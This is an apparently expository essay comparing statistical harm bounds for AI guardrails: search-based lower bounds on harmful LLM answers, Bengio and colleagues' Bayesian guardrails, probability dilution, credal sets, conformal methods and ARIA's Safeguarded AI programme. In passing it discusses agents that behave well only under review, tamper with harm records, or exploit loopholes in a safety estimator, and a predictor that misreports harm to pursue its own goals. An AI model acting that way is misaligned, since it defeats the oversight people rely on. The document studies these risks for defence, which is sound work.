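Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt, and the bound needs no confidence level. They treat the model's possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. The probabilities of the harmful answers found by a search add up to a lower bound on the total probability of harm. The search uses the model's internal activations to pick the branches that look most harmful. If the activations are a poor guide, the bound will be low but still correct, and more searching can't lower it.

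They compared the search with plain sampling on four prompts, limiting each method to 1,000 generated tokens. Plain sampling produced no harmful answers, so its Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of harm always started at zero. The upper end ranged from 0.038 to 0.284, depending on the prompt and settings. The search almost always found a lower bound above zero, though it was sometimes as low as $10^{-34}$. The highest was 1.3 in a million, for a small Llama model asked about the best ways to rob a bank.

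This bound is valid only for the definition of harm used. For three of the prompts, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. One answer to a request for tools to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi network counted as harmful because it named a common network tool, although it also warned that such hacking is illegal.

A lower bound can refute a claim of safety. If a provider claimed that the chance of a harmful answer to the bank question was below one in a million, the search would disprove it without any argument about priors or sampling. But a lower bound near zero is not evidence of safety, because the harmful answers may lie in branches the search did not reach. The same tree could also give a sound upper bound, one minus the probability of all the harmless answers found, but this would usually stay close to 1 because a model spreads its probability over a vast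 number of answers.

The Clopper-Pearson method would need about 3.7 million harmless answers to this one prompt to give an upper bound near one in a million. The 1,000 tokens in the bank test were enough for only about 35 answers. At the settings that gave the highest lower bound, the two methods together bound the harm probability at no less than 1.3 in a million and, with 95% confidence, no more than one in ten.

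## How do Bayesian harm bounds compare?

Bayesian harm bounds can account for harms that have never happened, because they work with theories about how harm comes about. For example, an engineer who reads the code of a payment tool may notice that it pays twice when the network is slow, even if this has never happened. A Bayesian bound can use her finding, but a coverage guarantee can't, because it relies on the outcomes of past cases.

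Bengio and colleagues proved two such bounds in their 2024 paper. Both start with a possibly infinite list of theories. Each theory assigns a probability to every possible observation and a probability of harm to every context, such as an agent's situation together with its proposed action. Both assume that one theory is true and has a prior weight above zero. The guardrail updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation. It can't identify the true theory for certain, so it needs an upper bound on that theory's harm probability.

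### Independent observations

The first bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that no two theories predict the same distribution. The posterior weight of the true theory then tends to 1, so it eventually exceeds every other theory's weight and stays larger. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound.

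The proof is short. Let the chosen theory have weight $w$ and harm probability $h$, and let the true theory have $w^*$ and $h^*$. The chosen theory has the largest product, so $wh \ge w^*h^*$. The true theory has the largest weight, so $w^* \ge w$. Therefore

$$w^* h \ge w h \ge w^* h^*, \quad\text{and so}\quad h \ge h^*.$$

The bound can fail while a rival theory has more weight than the true one. Suppose the true theory has a weight of 0.1 and a harm probability of 10%, and a rival has a weight of 0.9 and a harm probability of 2%. The rival has the larger product of weight and harm probability, so the guardrail's bound is 2%, below the true 10%. The theorem guarantees that such errors stop after a finite number of observations, but it doesn't give the number, so a company that relied on it would never know whether it had collected enough.

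### Observations that depend on each other

The second bound has no such waiting period and doesn't require independent observations, so its theories can describe agents that learn, users who adapt and conditions that drift.

1. Let $W_t$ be 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true theory after $t$ observations. By Bayes' rule, each new observation $z$ multiplies $W_t$ by $P_{\mathrm{mix}}(z)/P^*(z)$. Here $P^*$ is the true theory's probability for the observation, and $P_{\mathrm{mix}}$ is the average over all theories, weighted by their current posterior weights.
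2. The observation comes from the true theory, so the expected value of this factor, summed over the observations that are possible under the true theory, is

$$\sum_z P^*(z)\,\frac{P_{\mathrm{mix}}(z)}{P^*(z)} = \sum_z P_{\mathrm{mix}}(z) \le 1.$$

   $W_t$ therefore does not grow in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale.
3. By Ville's inequality, $W_t$ stays below $1/\delta$ times its starting value with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the posterior weight of the true theory then never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight.
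4. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The combined weight is never more than 1, so the guardrail keeps every theory with a weight of at least $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory stays in the set.
5. The highest harm probability in the set is then at least the true one:

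$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \text{true theory}) \le \max_{i \,\in\, \text{set}} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \text{theory } i).$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound holds at every step and in every context $x$ at once. An attacker therefore can't invalidate it by searching for the context where the guardrail is weakest, whereas the same search can invalidate a conformal guarantee. The impossibility result for conditional coverage doesn't apply either, because the bound is not distribution-free. The proof of that result uses an alternative world with one tiny group of harmful contexts. That world matters here only if it is on the list of theories, and if it has enough weight, the guardrail blocks the actions in that group.

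The limit in step 3 can't be raised in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the true theory gives the first observation a probability of $\delta$, a rival theory gives it a probability of 1, and the two agree about everything afterwards. With $\delta = 0.05$, that observation occurs in 5% of histories. If the true theory started with a small prior weight, its weight falls to about a twentieth of its starting value and stays there.

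### The 95% is a coverage statement

Step 3 calculates its probability under the true theory, so the 95% is a frequency over repeated histories that the true theory generates. Like the 95% of the Clopper-Pearson bound, it is not a posterior probability. The objection in Jaynes's astronaut example also applies to this guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues' bound is also a coverage guarantee, but it assumes realisability instead of exchangeability. The prior doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs, and almost any weights will do as long as the true theory has enough. PAC-Bayes priors don't have to express beliefs either, but a bad one makes the bound visibly looser. With Bengio and colleagues' bound, the user has to choose $\alpha$ below $\delta$ times the weight of the true theory without knowing which theory that is, and can't tell from the output if $\alpha$ is too high.

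With 1,024 equally weighted theories, each has a weight of 1/1,024, so for $\delta = 0.05$ any $\alpha$ below about 0.00005 works. With an infinite list, the weights must shrink towards zero, so no single $\alpha$ works for every theory. Suppose the prior halves with each additional bit a theory takes to describe. A theory of 1,000 bits, about as much information as a long sentence, then has a weight of roughly $10^{-301}$, so $\alpha$ would have to be even smaller to work for it.

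### Ten arms that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are visible to the agent and either present or absent. A hidden list determines which features add to the reward. There are $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible lists, all equally probable at the start. An arm's average reward is the number of its features on the list, and each pull adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold set at roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous.

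The agent favours arms with high expected rewards and has at most 25 pulls. Each guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated probability of explosion exceeds a limit $C$, and the episode ends if every arm is blocked. The guardrails differ in how they estimate that probability, and the table shows their results over 10,000 episodes.

| Estimate of the harm probability | Result |
|---|---|
| The true probability, from a cheating guardrail that has the hidden list | Almost no explosions when $C$ is small, many when $C$ is 0.1 |
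| The average over all theories, weighted by the posterior | No explosions when $C$ is small, frequent ones when it is larger |
| The most pessimistic theory in the set, with $\alpha$ near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, because almost every arm is forbidden |
| The most pessimistic theory in the set, with $\alpha$ near 1 | Arms rarely forbidden, frequent explosions |
| The rule for independent observations | About as cautious as the set with $\alpha$ near 0 |

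Even the cheating guardrail does badly at $C$ = 0.1, because a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls compounds to a 93% risk per episode. With intermediate values of $\alpha$, the pessimistic guardrail behaved much like the average over theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

The theorem guarantees that the estimate is high enough at least $1 - 1{,}024\,\alpha$ of the time. This bound is negative for any $\alpha$ above 0.001, so the theorem guarantees nothing at a middling value such as 0.1. In a separate test without a guardrail, the estimates were high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because of the less dangerous arms. When an arm had a true explosion probability of 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low.

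Some of the over-caution at small $\alpha$ probably arises because the episodes are short. Two hidden lists that differ in one feature predict average rewards that differ by 1 on the arms with that feature, so each pull of such an arm shifts the log odds between the lists by 0.5 on average toward the true one. The guardrail needs a total shift of about 9.9, or 20 such pulls, to drop the wrong list at $\alpha$ = 0.00005, but an episode has only 25 pulls and only about half the arms have the feature. That one feature also greatly affects the risk, because an arm explodes on 2.3% of pulls if its average is two below the threshold and on 16% if its average is one below.

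### The cost of ruling out a rare harm

Suppose that the company's guardrail also starts with 1,024 equally weighted theories, and that the evidence has eliminated all but two. These agree about everything, except that one predicts harm from one payment in 10,000 and the other predicts none. Each harmless payment multiplies the odds of the pessimistic theory by 0.9999. The guardrail can drop it when the odds fall below about 0.00005, which takes about 99,000 harmless payments. For a harm rate $q$, the number is approximately

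$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta) + \ln(1/\text{prior weight})}{q} = \frac{3.0 + 6.9}{0.0001}.$$

The 3.0 also appears in the rule of three, which would need 30,000 harmless payments for the same limit. The 6.9 comes from starting with 1,024 candidates. Harmless cases alone are therefore even less informative here than in the binomial calculation, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes 9.9 million of them. If the company's tolerance is below the pessimistic theory's rate, the guardrail also blocks every payment until enough harmless cases accumulate, so those cases would have to come from elsewhere, such as human staff.

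The company can avoid this cost by giving the pessimistic theory less prior weight. If its weight is 1/25,000 of the other theory's, the prior alone excludes it from the set before the first payment. But then $\alpha$ is not below $\delta$ times the pessimistic theory's weight, so the guarantee doesn't apply if that theory is true.

A better way to reduce the number of observations needed is to find other evidence that separates the theories. Real theories rarely differ in only one rare prediction. If the pessimistic theory is that the payment tool retries without checking whether the first attempt succeeded, it also predicts what the source code looks like and what the tool logs when the network is slow. An observation that is twice as probable under the harmless theory counts for as much as 6,900 harmless payments, and 15 such observations are enough to drop the pessimistic theory. The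 best argument for Bayesian bounds on rare harms is that they can use this evidence, which coverage guarantees can't.

Reviewed actions can't distinguish the theory that an agent is always harmless from the theory that it behaves well only under review. If the second theory starts in the set the guardrail considers, it stays there, and the guardrail has to block every unreviewed action that the theory predicts to be harmful. This caution is correct if the theory deserves the weight it is given.

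Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar pair of theories, one in which the harm label means that harm occurred and one in which it means that somebody recorded harm. Both predict the same data while the recording works, so their relative weights stay the same. With a small enough $\alpha$, both are very probably in the set until the recording first fails. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. After a failure, the evidence tends to favour the second theory, which is wrong but matches the records.

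### When the true theory is missing

The derivation fails if the true theory has a prior weight of zero, and the resulting bound can then be lower than the true probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and a prior divided between two biased ones. Suppose the company has one theory in which 40% of a certain kind of action are harmful and another in which 60% are, and the true figure is 50%. Among 10,000 such actions, the number of harmful ones typically differs from 5,000 by about 50. If 4,950 are harmful, the odds in favour of the 40% theory are about $10^{17}$ to one, so the guardrail drops the other theory and reports a bound of 40%, which is too low. As data accumulate, the weight swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

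More generally, when the true theory is missing, the weight moves to the theories that best predict the observations overall, and rare harms have little influence on which theories those are. Suppose the true harm rate is one in 10,000. Theory A has this right but gives an everyday event a probability of 48% when it is really 50%. Theory B is right about the everyday event but puts the harm rate at one in a million. If each action provides one observation of both kinds, B predicts the data better. After about 23,000 actions, the guardrail can be expected to drop A and keep B, which understates the harm rate a hundredfold. The Clopper-Pearson bound would be unaffected, since it uses only the numbers of harms and actions.

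One remedy is a very broad list of theories. In his summary of the work, Bengio assumes a "sufficiently broad prior" and correctly notes that more computing power improves estimates of the posterior, without the need for unlimited data. However, the bound still becomes tight only as the evidence eliminates the pessimistic theories. A broader list also leaves less prior weight for each theory. If $\alpha$ is small enough to protect a theory of 1,000 bits, a pessimistic theory with a weight near one half and a harm rate of one in 10,000 stays in the set through about seven million harmless actions.

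Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over such a list either. A real system would use a neural network's estimate, but the theorem applies only to the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems and worry that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the estimator. A conformal method has the advantage here because it calibrates the actual estimator, errors included. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to find the most pessimistic plausible theory quickly at run time and how to limit over-caution.

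### How noisier data can lower the risk

A simpler alternative to using the most pessimistic theory is to use the posterior probability of harm, averaged over all theories. Satellite operators calculate a probability of this kind when two objects are about to pass close to each other. They estimate the separation from tracking data, treat the error as normally distributed, and calculate the probability of a collision. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines a problem with this method that aerospace researchers call probability dilution. Once the tracking error is large enough, increasing it further lowers the calculated probability of a collision.

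| Standard deviation of the tracking error in each direction | Calculated collision probability |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.001% |
| 35 m | 1.5% |
| 200 m | 0.12% |
| 1,000 m | 0.005% |

The calculated probability of collision first rises with the error in the data, as expected, and then falls. Very noisy data spread the distribution over such a large area that hardly any of it lies in the small region where the objects collide, so worse data appear to make the satellites safer.

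At the time of the study, a NASA group that assesses these encounters treated a collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. If the error in the data exceeds about 340 metres, the calculated probability for these two objects cannot reach that level, even if the estimate puts both in exactly the same place. An operator with such data who acted only on high-risk warnings would do nothing about two satellites that were certain to collide. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference (2016)* also describes this effect for data that point to a collision. The NASA group monitored every encounter with a probability above one in ten million, but an error of more than about 22 kilometres would keep a collision below that threshold too.

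Balch and colleagues trace dilution to a general result, the false confidence theorem. Whenever a probability distribution represents uncertainty about a fixed quantity, there are false statements to which that distribution will very probably give a high probability. For example, if the agent's true harm rate is 0.0003, the statement "the harm rate is not between 0.000299999 and 0.000300001" is false, but a smooth posterior will nearly always give it a probability close to 1. Nobody is likely to act on that statement, but in the satellite case the tiny region is the one where the objects collide.

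A Bayesian can reply that, if true separations are spread evenly over a wide area, the calculated probability matches the collision rate, so one in 20,000 encounters with a calculated probability of 0.005% will end in a collision. Most encounters are harmless, and poor data give little reason to think that this one is different. Balch and colleagues want to limit the share of impending collisions that the operator misses. They recommend moving the satellite whenever the uncertainty regions of the two objects overlap, which provides such a limit. But with an error of 1,000 metres, a 95% region for the separation has a radius of about 2.4 kilometres, and nearly all of the manoeuvres would be unnecessary.

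Another Bayesian reply is that the prior is at fault. A prior that is flat over positions favors large distances, because there is much more area far away than close by. The 2016 paper notes that statisticians have known about this problem since Charles Stein described it in 1959. If an operator gives a collision a prior probability of one in 1,000 and the data are very noisy, her final probability would be roughly the same, which is above the high-risk level. She could also treat poor data as a reason to track the objects again before deciding. These are good replies in the satellite case, but they don't refute the theorem, which applies to other priors as well.

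The same thing can happen to an AI guardrail. Suppose one of 10,000 folders contains the company's only backup, and the guardrail has no information about which. The average probability that deleting a given folder destroys the backup is 0.01%, so a guardrail with a tolerance of 0.1% approves the deletion. If it had narrowed the backup down to five folders, the probability for each would be 20%, and it would block deleting any of them. The 0.01% estimate is right for an agent that picks folders at random, but far too low for one that has found the backup and wants to delete it, unless the guardrail's theories include that motive.

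Bengio and colleagues' set of plausible theories, by contrast, contains one theory for each folder, in which that folder holds the backup. With $\alpha$ below 0.000005, the guardrail keeps all 10,000 theories and blocks every deletion until somebody provides better information. More ignorance makes this guardrail stricter, and the guarantee covers the agent's choice of folder. The theorem avoids the worst of false confidence because each theory has a prior probability above zero, whereas any exact position of a satellite has a prior probability of zero.

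### The 2026 argument about honest predictors

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) shift the main concern of the Scientist AI programme to the risk that training could produce a predictor with its own goals, which would misreport harm to achieve them. They call a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about.

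The Predictor is a neural network that learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language. Its training data distinguish facts from claims. A measurement counts as a fact, whereas a sentence from a website becomes "this source stated the following", so the Predictor has to explain the claim rather than imitate it. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. A guardrail withholds a prediction if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount.

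A Predictor is defined as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm, compared with never answering, by more than a tolerance the designers choose. A tolerance of 0.7 allows the odds to roughly double, so the probability of harm could rise from one in a million to two in a million, or from 10% to 18%.

The theorem groups all possible Predictors into bands with about the same training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band. Then at every step of training,

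$$P(\text{training has produced a dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

The proof only has to sum over the bands, so its conclusion depends almost entirely on $R$ and $C$. The case for a tiny $R$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. For a chatbot to slowly damage the mental health of 100 users, for example, the guardrail might have to miss 100 critical moments per user. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made each of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. The case for a modest $C$ is that training contains no signal that rewards danger, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.

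The independence assumed in the chatbot example is doubtful, but Bengio and colleagues use it only for illustration, and the theorem doesn't need it. A network's mistakes often have a common cause. If it misreads one style of conversation, it may miss all 10,000 moments, and the fraction could then be close to 1% instead of $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument weakens if harmful mistakes follow directions in which the Predictor can change with little effect on its loss. Nobody can calculate $C$ or $R$ directly. If $R$ were one in a trillion but training increased the dangerous fraction a trillionfold, the bound would be 1.

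This limits the probability that training produces a bad Predictor, whereas a harm bound limits the probability that a particular action causes harm. It also measures danger by the posterior, so a Predictor that overlooks a hazard is not considered dangerous if the data give no hint of that hazard. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, as well as deliberate misuse. The guardrail now relies on the Predictor's estimate of the posterior probability of harm instead of the most pessimistic plausible theory, so probability dilution is possible again. Bengio and colleagues expect the posterior to include hidden malicious agents where the evidence supports them, but this would not help where such evidence is missing.

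Several of the assumptions are familiar. The true theory must be among those considered, and the design supports this assumption by allowing causal models of any length in natural language, mathematics and code. The mechanisms that produce future events must be the same as those behind similar past events. This is a version of the assumption that the future resembles the past, but it applies to causal laws, so the mix of cases can change. Even with a perfect posterior, many individually acceptable predictions could add up to a large risk over a whole deployment, so the designers must separately check or assume that the total risk stays within the tolerance.

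If training reaches the posterior, that last condition alone makes the guarded system safe by the posterior's own standard, without any claim about $C$ or $R$. The theorem covers the earlier stages of training. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether $R$ is small by searching for dangerous Predictors with similar losses. Finding many would show that it is not small, but finding none would not prove that it is. A direct test of the final claim would count each training run as a single trial. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 produces a dangerous Predictor would take about 3,000 independent runs and a reliable way to recognise a dangerous Predictor in each.

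## How do credal sets compare?

A credal set bounds harm by its upper probability, the highest probability of harm under any distribution in the set. The bound holds if the true distribution is in the set. It can apply to a single action and doesn't require exchangeable data or a waiting period. As with Bengio and colleagues' set of plausible theories, enlarging the set to reflect greater ignorance can't lower the bound, so it avoids probability dilution.

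Suppose the company's agent is about to pay an invoice. The company knows that paying a genuine invoice causes harm 0.1% of the time and paying a forged one causes harm 30% of the time. It doesn't know what fraction of invoices are forged.

| What the company assumes about forged invoices | Bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1% are forged | 0.4% |
| Between 0% and 5% are forged | 1.6% |
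| Nothing | 30% |

A guardrail with a tolerance of 1% would approve the payment only in the first row, although all three rows use the same data. The bound in the second row is sound if the 5% limit is right, so somebody has to vouch for that limit.

Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*, argue that assuming the truth lies in the credal set is weaker than it looks, because people who are more uncertain can use a wider set. They also point out that if the set contains every possible prior, no finite amount of data makes the conclusions informative. Such a set includes the prior of someone who is certain that the agent does harm 99.9% of the time, and she will still be certain after 10,000 harmless actions. A useful set therefore has to exclude some distributions, and the methods below differ mainly in how they justify this.

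### A model that people can audit

In ARIA's programme, human experts vouch for the set. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), starts from the weakness of evaluations, which run a model on a finite list of prompts and estimate how often the answers are unsafe. Any problem an evaluation finds is real, but finding none gives very little confidence about prompting strategies that aren't on the list. Users can also build software that calls a model repeatedly in complicated ways, and there are even more such programs than prompts. Experts who try to provoke unsafe answers can't try everything either.

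He is right about prompts that nobody sampled. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can greatly change the probability of harm, which supports him. But an evaluation on randomly sampled real prompts bounds the average risk for similar users, so "very little confidence" is too harsh for that narrower claim.

Dalrymple would prefer a guarantee that holds for every member of an infinite family $I$ of plausible starting conditions:

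$$P(\text{unsafe outcome} \mid C) \le p \quad \text{for every } C \in I.$$

Each starting condition gives its own distribution over what happens next. Together these distributions act as a credal set, and $p$ limits the set's upper probability of harm, even if an attacker picks the starting condition.

The guardrail in this design, which Dalrymple calls a gatekeeper, has three parts built on frontier AI models:

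1. AI models help experts to write the world model and the safety specification. One specification he suggests limits the probability that the system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
2. Other AI models search for a proof that the system meets the specification. A simple program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.
3. A training process turns a powerful model into a controller whose behaviour is easy to verify. If verification fails during operation, a more cautious backup controller takes over.

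All the proofs depend on the world model, so Dalrymple requires teams of humans to audit it, and it must be in a language they can read. He also wants the language to express both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which doesn't, because some sets of possibilities have no natural probability distribution. In a model of an electricity grid, for example, engineers could estimate the distribution of demand from weather records, but they may have no basis for a probability that an attacker cuts a particular line. The proof then has to hold for whichever line the attacker cuts. One mathematical structure Dalrymple proposes to build on consists of closed convex sets of distributions, which is nearly the definition of a credal set.

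An audit is good at checking mechanisms that the auditors know about. An engineer can confirm that a model of the payment tool accounts for a slow network. But auditors who never thought of out-of-date customer records wouldn't notice that the model omits them, and the credal set would then exclude the truth. As a safeguard, Dalrymple wants software to check during operation whether incoming data fit the model. This should catch errors in everyday predictions, but if an error affects only a rare harm, the first sign of it may be the harm itself.

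He also says early applications of the method should have a solid scientific consensus behind them and be predictable in principle, so that the difficulty lies in the number of interacting parts. Electricity grids and supply chains could meet these conditions, but the company's agent probably couldn't, because it reads messages from strangers.

### How the programme changed

ARIA has since moved away from its original plan to demonstrate this design. The plan included £18 million for one organisation to develop the gatekeeper's machine learning. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that many of the necessary capabilities would arrive without a dedicated team. He had already thought it more likely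 than not that no applicant would succeed.

ARIA then cancelled the planned second round of funding for physical applications. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, became its director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives a further reason for the change of direction. The programme had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface. According to ARIA, the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available.

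In version 2.0 of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann confirms that the £18 million went to open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She adds that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, with cybersecurity first. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page describes a rolling call, opened on 4 September 2026, for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. A separate team will attack each system to test it.

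Ammann keeps the mathematics behind the credal bound, a framework that combines Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and her example of a specification is still an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. ARIA made the change for reasons of speed and politics, which are not evidence against such bounds. But the new work won't test them much either. A proof that a program never leaks a key mostly needs a model of the program and the machine it runs on, whereas a bound on the harm done by the company's agent needs a model of customers, criminals and banks. Ammann notes that as proof search improves, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to audit.

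### Conformal prediction as a credal set

Calibration data can also produce a credal set. Leonardo Cella and Ryan Martin showed how to get one from conformal prediction, by way of a number that the method already computes for each possible outcome. For an action $x$ and an outcome $y$, the conformal p-value is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x,y)\}}{n+1},$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the calibration scores and $\#$ counts the cases that fit the model at least as badly as $y$ would. The prediction set at error rate $\alpha$ contains every outcome with a p-value above $\alpha$.

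Cella and Martin treat each outcome's p-value as its plausibility. The upper probability of a group of outcomes is the largest p-value in the group, and the credal set contains every distribution that stays within these limits. At least one outcome must have a p-value of 1. Otherwise the upper probability of all outcomes together would be below 1, and the credal set would be empty.

Suppose the company's model considers three outcomes of an action, with p-values of 1 for harmless, 0.2 for minor harm and 0.01 for catastrophe.

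| Outcome | Lowest probability in the set | Highest probability in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.8 | 1 |
| Minor harm | 0 | 0.2 |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0.01 |
| Minor harm or catastrophe | 0 | 0.2 |

The upper probability of any harm is 0.2, the larger of the two values, rather than their sum, 0.21. This also gives the 0.8 in the first row. If a minor harm costs 100 dollars and a catastrophe a million, the highest expected loss is 10,019 dollars, nearly all of it from the catastrophe. It comes from the distribution with probabilities of 0.8 for no harm, 0.19 for a minor harm and 0.01 for a catastrophe.

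Caprio and colleagues prove that the credal set and the prediction sets contain the same information. The conformal prediction set at $\alpha$ is the smallest group of outcomes to which every distribution in the credal set gives a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. In the example with $\alpha = 0.05$, that group is "harmless" and "minor harm", which together have a probability of at least 0.99. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, prove the same for split conformal prediction with finitely many outcomes. They also show that the most two distributions in the credal set can differ on the probability of any event is the second-largest p-value, which is 0.2 in the example.

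The "1 +" in the formula counts the new case, so no p-value can be below $1/(n+1)$, the same floor as in conformal risk control. With 10,000 calibration cases, the upper probability of catastrophe can't fall below about 0.0001 for any action, even opening an empty text file. If a catastrophe costs a million dollars, this floor adds about 100 dollars to the bound on every action's expected loss.

The set also depends on the score. If the score is the same for every case and outcome, every p-value is 1 and the set contains all distributions, so the bound is vacuous. Two companies that applied different scores to the same log would get different harm bounds for the same action.

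### Is the truth in the conformal set?

Caprio and colleagues conclude that this credal set contains the true distribution, so nobody has to assume that it does. However, their conclusion holds only in a weaker sense than a guardrail needs. If it held in the stronger sense, a few thousand reviewed actions could replace the auditors.

The proof relies on the conformal coverage guarantee, which holds for every exchangeable distribution, and infers that all such distributions belong to the credal set. But one exchangeable distribution makes every action a catastrophe, so it can't belong to a set that limits the probability of catastrophe to 0.01. The guarantee holds for that distribution only because the calibration cases would then all be catastrophes too, which would change the p-values. Coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, but the credal set is computed from a single calibration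 set.

Coverage also averages over actions, as Chau and colleagues note. Suppose again that 1% of actions rely on out-of-date customer records and all of these cause harm. The model can't tell them from other actions, so the p-value for harm could be 0.01 for each action. The credal set for one of the harmful actions would then limit the probability of harm to 0.01 when it is really 1. The conformal guarantee still holds, because outcomes with a p-value of 0.01 or less may occur in up to 1% of cases. The credal set restates this guarantee about frequency as probabilities for a single action. Both require exchangeability, and Caprio and colleagues explicitly exclude distribution shift.

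The requirement that one p-value equals 1 creates a further danger. Suppose the agent does something unlike anything in the log, so that every outcome fits badly and the p-values are 0.003 for harmless, 0.002 for minor harm and 0.001 for catastrophe. Cella and Martin suggest two adjustments:

- Raise the largest value to 1 and leave the others alone. Catastrophe then has an upper probability of 0.001.
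- Divide all the values by the largest. Catastrophe then has an upper probability of 0.33.

Caprio and colleagues call raising the largest value more efficient, meaning that it gives a smaller set. It seems the wrong choice for a guardrail, because an unfamiliar action would get a lower harm bound than the ordinary one in the table. Chau and colleagues use this adjustment and acknowledge that it removes the warning an empty prediction set would give. They suggest reporting the original maximum separately. A guardrail could then block any action whose original maximum is very low.

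### Calibrating a learned credal set

A credal set that did contain the true distribution for each action would give a valuable conditional guarantee. In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) give an example in which outcome A has probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0 and 0.1. The prediction set containing A and B then covers the outcome with probability at least 0.9 in that particular case. Conformal prediction alone can guarantee this only on average.

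Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, reverse Cella and Martin's route. They start with a model that predicts a whole distribution over outcomes and use conformal prediction to find how far it is usually from the truth:

1. Collect calibration cases for which the true distribution over outcomes is known.
2. For each one, measure the distance between the predicted and the true distribution.
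3. Take the appropriate quantile of these distances, as in the computing-bill example.
4. For a new case, let the credal set contain every distribution closer to the prediction than that quantile.

If the cases are exchangeable, the set contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Suppose the company has 99 such actions and the 90th smallest distance between the predicted and true probability of harm is 0.03. If the model gives a new action a 1% probability of harm, the upper probability is 4%, and the set contains the true distribution for at least 90% of actions. A guardrail that approves only actions with an upper probability of at most 4% could still approve harmful actions up to 14% of the time, since the set may be wrong for the other 10%. The company can't lower that 10% below the usual floor of $1/(n+1)$, which is 1% here.

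The main obstacle is that the company's log records only whether an action was harmful, while the method needs training data that gives the probability of harm. Javanmardi and colleagues get these probabilities by asking many people about each example. They tested the method on ChaosNLI, a data set in which annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their credal sets contained the distribution of annotators' answers with the promised frequency. They acknowledge that annotators' votes give only a noisy version of the true distribution.

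Disagreement between the company's reviewers would measure how ambiguous an action is, not how likely it is to go wrong. Running each action repeatedly in a copy of the system would better estimate that likelihood, but 100 harmless runs only show, at 95% confidence, that the probability of harm is below 3%. That is too coarse for calibrating a bound on rare harm. Labeling 100 runs for each of 10,000 actions would also take one reviewer about eight years at one run a minute.

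Javanmardi and colleagues also consider a credal predictor of unknown quality. They correct it by applying conformal risk control to cases with known outcome distributions, which restores conditional coverage with high probability over the data. The cases where coverage fails can still all be of one kind, such as actions that rely on old records.

### Every distribution within a stated distance

The company could also centre a credal set on its calibration data. Maxime Cauchois and colleagues, whose method Gibbs and Candès contrasted with their own, choose a distance $\rho$ and calibrate so that coverage holds for every deployment distribution within $\rho$ of the calibration one. They allow a family of distance measures that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With that measure, if the guardrail's risk on the calibration distribution is $p$, its risk $r$ in deployment satisfies

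$$\mathrm{kl}(r\,\|\,p) \le \rho,$$

where kl is the same function as in the PAC-Bayes bound. The largest $r$ that satisfies this is the upper probability of harm over the whole set. For $\rho = 0.01$:

| Risk on the calibration distribution | Highest risk within the distance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.38% |
| One in a million | 0.16% |

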